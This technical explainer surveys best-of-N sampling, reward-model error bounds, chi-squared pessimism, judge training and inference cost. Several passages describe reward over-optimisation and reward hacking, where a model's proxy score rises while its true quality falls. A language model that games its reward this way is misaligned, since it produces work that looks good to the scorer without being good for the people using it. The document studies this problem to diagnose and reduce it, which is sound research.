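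As the earlier section on KL divergence showed, best-of-N makes no answer more than $N$ times as probable as it is under the reference model. So if the squared error averages $\varepsilon^2$ over the reference model's answers, it averages at most $N\varepsilon^2$ over best-of-N's answers, and the average size of the error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this limit is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1, the entire scale, for 10,000.

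Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score of 1, and the reward model scores everything else correctly. The model's mean squared error is then 0.0001, so its root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Best-of-10,000 draws at least one of these worthless answers 63% of the time. When it does, it returns a worthless answer unless a good answer in the sample also has a perfect score.

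The paper compares best-of-N with a better target distribution $\pi^*$, such as one that returns only good answers. The regret is the difference between the target's average true reward and best-of-N's. It depends on the coverage coefficient

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

which measures how much more probable the target makes its own answers than the reference model does. If the target returns only the one answer in 200 that is good, and keeps their relative frequencies, $C$ is 200. Huang and colleagues proved that, once $N$ is large enough relative to $C$,

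$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The fraction shrinks as more samples make a good answer easier to find, and the square root grows as best-of-N reaches answers that the reward model misjudges.

With the best $N$, the regret is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and the paper proves that best-of-N can't guarantee less. No method can guarantee less than $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, ten times as large. Best-of-N does worse than this bound because raising $N$ is its only way to find better answers, and a larger $N$ also loosens the limit on how far a mistaken score can raise an answer's probability.

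This gap disappears when answers are either right or wrong, because the target then multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, and a well-chosen $N$ is close to optimal. The gap can be large when the target raises some answers' probabilities far more than others. For example, with normally distributed rewards of standard deviation 1 and $\beta = 1$, RLHF's exponential optimum has a coverage coefficient of 2.7, but the factor by which it raises the probability of the highest-reward answers has no upper limit.

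### The chi-squared alternative

Huang and colleagues propose a method called inference-time pessimism, which uses one setting for the number of samples and another for caution. It aims at the distribution that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(y)] - \beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

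This is the RLHF objective with chi-squared divergence in place of KL divergence. Because it squares the probability ratios, it penalises large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily. The solution is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where the cutoff $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers that score below the cutoff disappear. Above it, the multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, where RLHF's multiplier grows exponentially.

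To sample from this distribution, the algorithm draws $N$ answers, scores them and finds the cutoff at which the multipliers average 1. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. No multiplier can exceed roughly $1/\beta$, however large $N$ is, and the algorithm needs roughly $1/\beta$ samples, or about 10 for $\beta = 0.1$. The same accept-or-reject procedure could need $e^{1/\beta}$ samples, or about 22,000, to imitate RLHF's exponential optimum.

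The experiments used tasks with checkable answers. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, the researchers compared the two methods with a limit of 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The figures below are percentage changes in accuracy relative to a single sample, each with a margin of about one point.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
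|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism prevented the damage from the weakest reward model and made little difference with the better ones. The comparison favoured pessimism, because the researchers tuned its $\beta$ but fixed best-of-N at 8,192 samples. The results therefore show that pessimism protects against drawing too many samples, but not that it beats best-of-N with a sensible number. The theory predicts little difference on these tasks anyway, since their answers are either right or wrong.

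### Best-of-N is optimal for win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. The two argue that squared error is an odd way to judge a reward model that learned from preference pairs, because doubling every score would change the squared error but not which answer best-of-N returns. They instead use the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the chance that the reward model puts two random answers from the reference model in the wrong order (a tie under either the learned or the true reward, but not both, counts as half an error). They also measure success by the win rate against the reference model instead of the average reward.

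Their measure of coverage is

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \sum_y \max\{0,\ \pi^*(y) - M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\},$$

the part of the target's probability that remains out of reach when no answer may become more than $M$ times as probable. For a target that returns only the one answer in 200 that is good, this is one half at $M = 100$ and zero at $M = 200$. They prove that best-of-N's win rate falls short of the target's by at most a constant times

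$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_M, \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

As before, the loss from reward error grows with $N$ and the loss from poor coverage shrinks, but there is now also a matching lower bound. It shows that for some reward functions, no method that only samples and scores answers can improve on best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ by more than a logarithmic factor.

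Best-of-N still over-optimises if $N$ is too large, so Sriraman and Block also give a variant that avoids this. It draws $N$ answers, keeps the highest-scoring fraction $1/M$, and returns one of those at random. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $M = 20$, it picks at random from the top 50. The variant's error term is $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, which doesn't grow with $N$. Drawing more samples only makes the cutoff for the top 5% more precise.

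The variant works well in the example from the previous section, where 30% of answers were good stories and 1% were overrated page-long ones. With $M = 4$ and many samples, the top quarter is 4% page-long stories and 96% good ones. The average gold reward is 0.97, compared with 0.90 for best-of-N at its best and 0.26 at $N = 256$. The chi-squared method with $\beta = 0.3$ also reaches 0.97. But $M$ still needs tuning. With $M = 20$, a fifth of the returned answers are page-long and the gold reward drops to 0.84. With $M = 100$, all of them are page-long.

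Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a large $N$ isn't a concern, since their variant performs similarly and has an extra setting. The paper is purely theoretical, so how well the variant works with real reward models is still unknown.

### Why the two results agree

The two papers prove different things about best-of-N. Suppose nearly all of a model's stories have true rewards between 0 and 0.1, but one in 1,000 is a masterpiece with a reward of 1. The reward model ranks the ordinary stories correctly but scores the masterpieces as average. Best-of-10 then has an average reward of about 0.09, while a method that always found a masterpiece would average 1, so the error loses most of the available reward. The error reduces the win rate much less, since best-of-10 beats a random story about 91% of the time and a masterpiece would do so almost 100% of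 the time.

Huang's proof that best-of-N is suboptimal relies on cases like this, where rare answers account for much of the average reward. Sriraman and Block point out that such answers hardly affect the win rate, so the proof doesn't apply to it. They also show that a small pairwise error doesn't ensure a small loss of average reward, so their own guarantee is limited to win rate. On that measure, they show that the chi-squared method can do far worse than their variant.

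A reward model can have a small pairwise error and a large squared error, or the reverse. A model that doubles every score has no pairwise error but may have a large squared error. If many answers are almost equally good, tiny random errors will put many pairs in the wrong order while the squared error stays close to zero. When answers are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate are the same up to a constant, and the papers agree that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

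As with Gui's theorem, which result applies depends on whether the size of an improvement matters. Huang's warning applies when it does, as for an editor looking for one outstanding story among hundreds.

Neither theorem gives a usable value for $N$. If a reward model misorders a quarter of all pairs, $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ reaches 1 at $N = 4$, where the bound already allows best-of-N the largest possible loss. Yet experiments with reward models of about this accuracy have found gains at 16 or 64 samples. The theorems cover the worst possible arrangement of errors, and real errors are usually less harmful.

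### Soft and regularised best-of-N

Other methods keep the $N$ samples but choose among them less greedily. Soft best-of-N, which the section on KL divergence introduced, returns sample $y_i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\hat r(y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\hat r(y_j)/\tau}}.$$

A temperature $\tau$ near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very high one gives a random sample. The table applies several rules to the four glove stories from the first section. For the chi-squared method, the table shows the ideal probabilities.

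| Score | Best-of-4 | Soft, $\tau = 1$ | Chi-squared, $\beta = 1$ | Random choice from top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 58% | 53% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 24% | 31% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 13% | 16% | 0% |
| −0.3 | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, at a fixed temperature, soft best-of-N's KL divergence from RLHF's exponential optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* analyses the same rule with an imperfect reward model and finds that smoothing reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor. Huang and colleagues note that the exponential optimum can fall short of the best guarantee for average reward whatever the temperature, because it can still raise an overrated answer's probability enormously.

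Regularised best-of-N instead subtracts a penalty from each score and returns the sample with the highest total. Ichihara and colleagues describe two versions, both from earlier work by Jinnai's group. One penalises the KL divergence between the reference model and a model that always gives answer $y$. That divergence is simply $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so the rule becomes

$$\arg\max_i \ \hat r(y_i) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x).$$

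It favours answers that the reference model finds probable. Since every additional token lowers the probability, it also favours short ones.

The other version penalises answers that differ from the rest of the samples:

$$\arg\max_i \ \hat r(y_i) - \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big),$$

where $e_i$ is an embedding of answer $i$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and $\cos$ measures how similar two embeddings are. This could catch a rambling page among two-sentence stories. It would also count against an unusually original story, which is a serious drawback for creative writing.

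Ichihara and colleagues explain why such penalties help by studying a version that samples from the KL-penalised optimum instead of picking one answer. It maximises the average reward in the worst case, when an adversary may lower the scores by amounts $\Delta(y)$ that satisfy

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1.$$

Under this limit, an answer with probability one half can lose at most $0.69\beta$, while an answer with probability one in 100 can lose up to $4.6\beta$. The method in effect assumes the reward model may be most wrong about rare answers. In tests on the AlpacaFarm data and Anthropic's dialogue data, it outperformed many existing selection methods in a variety of settings. A much simpler rule that regularises by answer length did as well or better, which suggests that much of the reward models' error on these datasets was length bias.

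### Estimating a good N from data

All of these methods have a setting to tune, and the reward model's scores can't guide the choice. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with GSM8K in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. For three small models, they stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 test problems and selected among them with a version of OASST, the weakest reward model in Huang's experiments. As $N$ increased, the average score of the selected answer kept rising, while accuracy rose and then fell.

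A developer could find the peak by obtaining the true reward for many answers to each prompt. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tunes $N$ this way, but doing so is expensive when the true reward is a person's opinion. Schweisthal and colleagues need only one observed outcome per prompt, such as whether a user liked a deployed model's single answer. Their method works even with a commercial model that doesn't reveal its probabilities.

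The method weights each logged outcome using the formula for best-of-N's output distribution from the section on KL divergence. If a logged answer outscores a fraction $F$ of the model's other answers, its outcome gets a weight of about $N F^{N-1}$. To estimate $F$, the developer draws fresh answers to the same prompt and finds the fraction that score lower. The weighted average of the logged outcomes then estimates how well best-of-N would have done. The developer can use the same fresh answers for every $N$.

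Weighted averages are noisy, so the estimator starts from a model that predicts outcomes:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average over prompts of}\ \Big[\hat\mu(\text{selected answer}) + w_N\,\big(\text{observed outcome} - \hat\mu(\text{logged answer})\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the predicted outcome, averaged over the answers that best-of-N would select, and $w_N$ is the weight. The correction removes bias from poor predictions and is small when the predictions are good. In a simulation with deliberately poor predictions, the average error at $N = 256$ was 0.369 using the predictions alone and 0.003 with the correction.

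The estimate's uncertainty grows quickly with $N$, though. The 95% confidence interval was 0.052 wide for $N = 8$ and 0.455 for $N = 256$. At $N = 256$, an answer at the 90th percentile has practically no weight, while one at the 99th percentile has a weight of about 20, so a few logged answers determine the estimate.

Choosing the $N$ with the highest estimate can therefore mean choosing one that scored well by chance. The paper's more cautious rule calculates a lower confidence bound on each candidate $N$'s improvement over a single sample and picks the $N$ with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it uses $N = 1$. In tests that paired Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, with the weak reward model, always drawing 256 samples often gave worse answers than drawing one. Choosing the $N$ with the highest estimate did so less often, and the cautious rule did so least often.

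A developer would need many more story ratings than logged GSM8K outcomes to locate the peak as precisely, because ratings vary from reader to reader, while GSM8K answers are either right or wrong. The method also uses one $N$ for all prompts, even though prompts that rarely yield a good answer need more samples.

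## Does a more accurate reward model help selection and training equally?

A more accurate reward model usually improves best-of-N, but it may do little for a model trained by reinforcement learning. The most accurate reward models sometimes give worse training results than less accurate ones. Accuracy here means how often the reward model ranks answers correctly, usually in pairs. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of $N$ answers from a model that doesn't change. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, and on how well the reward model judges answers that the language model starts to write only during training.

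### The same ranking with different training signals

Suppose a language model is equally likely to write any of four stories about a lost glove, and two reward models both rank the stories correctly. One gives them widely spread scores. The other gives them nearly equal scores and uses the rest of its range for answers that the language model almost never writes.

| | Wide scores | Narrow scores |
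|---|---|---|
| Scores, best story first | 0.9, 0.3, −0.3, −0.9 | 0.03, 0.01, −0.01, −0.03 |
| Variance of the scores | 0.45 | 0.0005 |
| Best story's share with best-of-4 | 68% | 68% |
| Best story's share after one training step | 31% | 25% |
| Best story's share in the RLHF optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.8% | 33% |

Best-of-4 returns the best story whenever it is among the four samples, so both reward models give the same result. The training step is the simplest form of reinforcement learning. It changes each story's log-probability, before rescaling, by

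$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. For the best story this is 0.225 with the wide scores and 0.0075 with the narrow ones. The last row differs because the RLHF optimum depends on score differences divided by $\beta$. A developer could reach the same optimum with the narrow scores by making $\beta$ thirty times smaller, but training would still begin thirty times more slowly.

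*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. To raise the average reward by a given amount, reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the scores for the starting model's answers. A variance 900 times smaller, as in the table, raises this minimum about tenfold.

Training a language model with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if the reward model gives almost the same score to every likely answer. A reward model that ranks nearly every pair of answers in the wrong order can work faster if it scores one good answer much higher than all the others. But it helps only a language model that already writes that good answer occasionally, so no reward model is best for every starting model. These results assume exact gradients and that the probability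 of each answer can be adjusted separately. But for best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

Multiplying the narrow scores by 30 would remove the difference in the table. GRPO, as described in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), does something similar automatically by subtracting the average score of a group of answers and dividing by the group's standard deviation. But training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, and Razin and colleagues warn that rescaling can amplify the noise in that estimate. Rescaling didn't change the pattern in their preliminary experiments, although they don't rule out that more sophisticated versions could.

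### Testing accuracy against score spread

The same team finetuned Pythia-2.8B and then trained it by reinforcement learning with six reward models separately, using ArmoRM's scores as the gold reward. Five of the reward models had learned from different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They ranked only 59% to 66% of Pythia's answer pairs correctly, and their variances were between 0.31 and 0.63. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed closer together, which kept every pair correctly ranked but lowered the variance to 0.11 on the same scale.

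The squeezed version of ArmoRM raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the proxies worked better than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. A less accurate reward model with widely spread scores can therefore be better for a short run but worse for a long one.

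After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy is due in large part to the squeezed reward model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so it isn't good evidence that accuracy usually hurts. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise as much.

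The choice of answers in the accuracy test also matters. The reward model trained only on Pythia's answers ranked 63% of pairs from the public dataset correctly, while the one trained only on the public dataset ranked 76% correctly, so a benchmark built from that dataset would favour the second. On Pythia's own answers, the first was more accurate, with 66% correct against 59%. Razin and colleagues found that reward models accurate only on other models' answers tended to cause reward hacking.

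### What benchmark scores predict

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models' benchmark scores predict their usefulness. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A separate set of questions has several correct answers each.

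On seven other benchmarks, the team used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an openly available finetuned model. The reward models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The team then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
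| Nine built on Tülu models, with training prompts like those used for PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tülu, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately poor ones | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their figures can't be compared with each other.)

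The three reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results with best-of-16, but PPO with the top-scoring one raised Tülu's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. The nine reward models in the first row all led to nearly the same PPO result, even though their benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points. A very bad reward model still ruins PPO, so benchmark accuracy is useful for ruling out the worst ones.

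Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same family as the language model it trains. They don't establish why, but they found that reward models slightly favour text by the model they were built from, and that a lower KL penalty didn't remove the gap. A developer using best-of-N can take the top reward model from the benchmark, but for PPO they recommend applying that model's training recipe to one's own language model.

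The correlation of 0.87 may not hold for stronger language models or for stories. The team chose a fairly weak model to generate the answers because stronger ones gave too many correct answers for selection to make much difference. Most of the tasks also have checkable answers, unlike stories.

Earlier benchmarks showed a similar split between selection and training. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher scores produced larger best-of-N gains on code and mathematics. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse language models after RLHF.

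### Judges that reason before they answer

A generative reward model reads two answers and writes a verdict instead of giving scores, so it avoids the problem of scores being too close together. Its accuracy and the training results can still diverge. The most detailed study of this so far is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026), which looked at short stories.

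The experiment started with 21,000 pairs of human-written Reddit stories. Both stories in a pair answered the same prompt, and the one with more votes counted as preferred. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model finetuned on these pairs, which agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. Smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were then trained on the gold evaluator's labels for further pairs of Reddit stories.

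The team trained two kinds of judge at each size. It used SFT to train answer-only judges to output "A" or "B", and GRPO to train reasoning judges, which wrote out their reasoning first and were rewarded for reaching the right verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size. At 4 billion parameters, GRPO raised agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%, while a judge trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning reached only 64.7%.

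The researchers then used each judge to train a story-writing model with online DPO. The model wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the pair was discarded if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the researchers sampled stories for a fixed set of prompts and had the gold evaluator compare them. They converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. The table shows how much higher the best rating was with an answer-only judge than with a reasoning judge of the same size.

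| Story model | Judge | Answer-only lead in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges led in seven of the eight settings, and five of the intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals account only for the limited number of comparisons, not for how much the result would change if the team repeated the training.

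The advantage of answer-only judges also grew after the models' ratings peaked. Models trained with these judges lost an average of 60 points between their best rating and the end of training, while models trained with reasoning judges lost 130. One run with a reasoning judge showed the kind of over-optimisation Gao's team described. Over the last 140 steps, the story model's rating by that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

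A separate test compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from different stages of its training. The version that agreed with the gold evaluator 79.2% of the time trained a better story model than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the story model. For a 4-billion-parameter story model, the best answer-only judge had 14 billion parameters. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter version.

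### Why the more accurate judge can train a worse model

The kind of mistakes a judge makes can matter more than how often it errs. Suppose judge A errs at random on 15% of pairs. Judge B is right on every pair except those where exactly one story ends with a moral. On those pairs it picks the story with the moral, which is the worse one half the time.

If 10% of the stories have a moral, 18% of pairs contain exactly one story with a moral, and judge B is right on 91% of all pairs, compared with 85% for judge A. But judge A's mistakes tend to cancel out over many training updates, while judge B's all push the model toward morals. Once half the stories have a moral, judge B's accuracy has fallen to 75%, while judge A's is still 85%. Best-of-N would keep sampling from the original model, so judge B's accuracy on pairs of its candidates would stay at 91%. Even so, best-of-16 with judge B would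 return a story with a moral 81% of the time.

Raychev and colleagues consider such a shift possible but did not measure it. Their experiment also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because one kind of judge was trained with SFT and the other with GRPO. They did not test best-of-N, where the more accurate reasoning judges might do better because the model generating the candidates doesn't change. However, the judges' accuracy was tested on human-written stories, so their accuracy on model-written stories is unknown.

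A more serious doubt is that the gold evaluator was itself a trained model. It was an answer-only Qwen3 model, like the judges that came out ahead, so shared preferences could explain part of their lead. High ratings also coincided with repetitive writing. When both models had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the top-rated stories from the model trained with the answer-only judge had the same opening line.

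The researchers checked two settings with a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It preferred the answer-only stories in 42 of 80 comparisons: 17 of 40 with the 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with the 14-billion-parameter ones. The gold ratings imply about 60 of 80. This small check can't settle which kind of judge is better, but it suggests that the gold evaluator exaggerates the answer-only advantage. No people judged the generated stories.

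### How well DPO's implicit reward ranks answers

A model trained with DPO can also score answers by its implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. A developer could use this score to select among samples or to label new pairs for online DPO. An explicit reward model can be trained on the same pairs, with the same loss and starting model. It differs only in computing the score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer.

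Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model on six preference datasets. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equal, and the explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead more than 90% of the time, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower. The explicit model also gave better results in training. After two rounds of further DPO on fresh answers, Gemma-2B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when the explicit model labelled the answers, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward was used.

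In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. If the preferred answer to a question is "Yes", DPO makes "Yes" more probable, and some of that probability may come from "Certainly". The implicit reward for "Certainly" then falls, although it means the same thing. An explicit reward model is likely to raise both scores, because it represents the two answers similarly.

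In a controlled test, explicit and implicit reward models were both trained to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. Both ranked every pair correctly in the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. The gap was much smaller with realistic chat data. Explicit models ranked 75% of new pairs correctly and implicit ones 65%, and after paraphrasing or translation the figures were 67% and 60%. On mathematics and code, implicit models did better, 72% to 62%.

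### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. Under these conditions, a separate reward model shouldn't help, because it learns only from the preference pairs, which DPO can use directly.

In the paper's experiments, the separate reward model did help. Ordinary DPO raised the win rate of a Pythia-1.4B model, finetuned to summarise Reddit posts, from 26.2% to 49.7% against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as judge. In a second run, a reward model trained on the same preference pairs ranked 25 new summaries per post, and DPO used the best and worst as a pair. This run started from the same SFT model, used the same loss and number of updates, and reached 56.1%. The spread of the reward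 model's scores can't explain the improvement, because DPO used only which summary ranked higher.

The paper's explanation is that judging is often simpler than writing, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. A simple judge takes fewer examples to learn. Training against it then searches only among language models that are optimal for some simple judge, whereas DPO has to search among all language models.

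Razin and colleagues accept that this could explain why RLHF produces better language models than DPO, but they show that it doesn't explain why the implicit reward is less accurate. A DPO model can learn to rank correct answers above incorrect ones without learning to write correct answers. It can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is 148, so if the total probability began at one in a billion, it could still be only about one in seven million after training.

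One test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, but the DPO-trained model that supplied the implicit reward produced no correct routes.

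## What does best-of-N cost at inference, and when is finetuning cheaper?

Each best-of-N request costs a little more than N times as much as generating a single answer. Finetuning costs a lot upfront but adds almost nothing to the cost of each request, so it becomes cheaper once the model has handled enough requests. For a small model, the break-even point can be anywhere from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of requests, depending mostly on how much human work the training takes.

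### The cost of one request

A best-of-N request costs one reading of the prompt, $N$ generations and $N$ scorings:

$$C_N = c_{\text{prompt}} + N c_{\text{gen}} + N c_{\text{score}}.$$

An ordinary reward model reads the prompt and the answer but writes nothing. Reading takes less computing time than writing, because a model can read all the tokens of a text in parallel but has to write them one at a time. Generative reward models that write out their reasoning lose this advantage.

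For example, a language model and its reward model might each have 8 billion parameters, with 200-token prompts and 500-token answers. If generating a million tokens costs $0.20 and reading a million costs $0.05, then for every 1,000 requests, reading the prompts costs $0.01, generating one answer per prompt costs $0.10, and scoring those answers costs $0.035. Single answers without scoring therefore cost $0.11, while best-of-16 costs $2.17, almost 20 times as much.

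### Waiting time, memory and streaming

A server can generate the $N$ answers in parallel, so the user does not have to wait $N$ times as long. However, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives three reasons why larger batches can take longer. Some answers have to wait when the server is full, each step is slower when the server generates more answers at once, and the batch is finished only when its longest answer is. If answer lengths are roughly normally distributed with a mean of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, the longest of 16 averages 677 tokens, which adds 35% to the wait.

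Best-of-N also prevents streaming, where the user sees each word as the model writes it, because the system can't choose an answer until it has scored all the candidates. At 50 tokens per second, a user would wait about 14 seconds for the best of 16 answers, but would see the first words of a streamed answer almost immediately.

Each unfinished answer also takes up memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token so far. In a model built like Llama 3 8B, 16 answers of 500 tokens need about 1 gigabyte, on top of 16 gigabytes for the model's weights and another 16 for a reward model of the same size. Memory becomes a serious limit when $N$ is large or answers are long. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reports that one 80-gigabyte GPU could generate at most 120 answers at once. To generate more, a developer has to add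 GPUs or make the user wait for several batches.

### When finetuning pays for itself

Suppose a finetuned model's single answers are as good as best-of-N's. Each request to the finetuned model then saves $N-1$ generations and $N$ scorings. If training costs $T$, finetuning is cheaper after

$$R^* = \frac{T}{(N-1)\,c_{\text{gen}} + N c_{\text{score}}}$$

requests. With $N = 16$ and the prices above, the saving is $2.06 per 1,000 requests.

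The training cost estimate is for one DPO run on 60,000 preference pairs. Each pair is assumed to have two texts of 700 tokens, counting the prompt, for a total of 84 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the frozen reference model takes two more. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would finish in under four hours, costing about $9 at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. Real training is usually less efficient, so the table uses $50. It also uses an assumed cost of $15,000 a month for an engineer.

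| What the training cost includes | Cost | Break-even number of requests | Time to break even at 10,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | $50 | 24,000 | 2.4 days |
| Twenty runs, to find good settings | $1,000 | 485,000 | 7 weeks |
| Twenty runs and a month of an engineer's time | $16,000 | 7.8 million | 2 years |
| All of that and a $500,000 contract for preference data | $516,000 | 250 million | 69 years |

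Computation is therefore a small part of the cost of finetuning a model this size. The last row applies only if best-of-N can use a ready-made reward model. If the developer has to collect preference data to train a reward model, that cost is the same for both methods and doesn't affect which is cheaper.

The result also depends on the assumption of equal quality. If the finetuned model only matches best-of-4, the saving falls to $0.44 per 1,000 requests, and twenty training runs take 2.3 million requests to pay off instead of 485,000. The calculation also assumes that the finetuned model costs the same per token to run. A developer who has to rent a dedicated GPU for it would pay $60 a day. At 10,000 requests a day, best-of-16 on a shared service would cost $22 a day, so finetuning would never pay for itself at that volume.

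### What each doubling of N buys

Each doubling of $N$ roughly doubles the cost but improves the answers less than the one before. The next table uses the same prices and assumes normally distributed rewards and a perfect reward model.

| $N$ | Cost per 1,000 requests | Win rate against a single answer | Average gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.11 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | $0.28 | 67% | 0.56 |
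| 4 | $0.55 | 80% | 1.03 |
| 8 | $1.09 | 89% | 1.42 |
| 16 | $2.17 | 94% | 1.77 |
| 32 | $4.33 | 97% | 2.07 |
| 64 | $8.65 | 98% | 2.34 |

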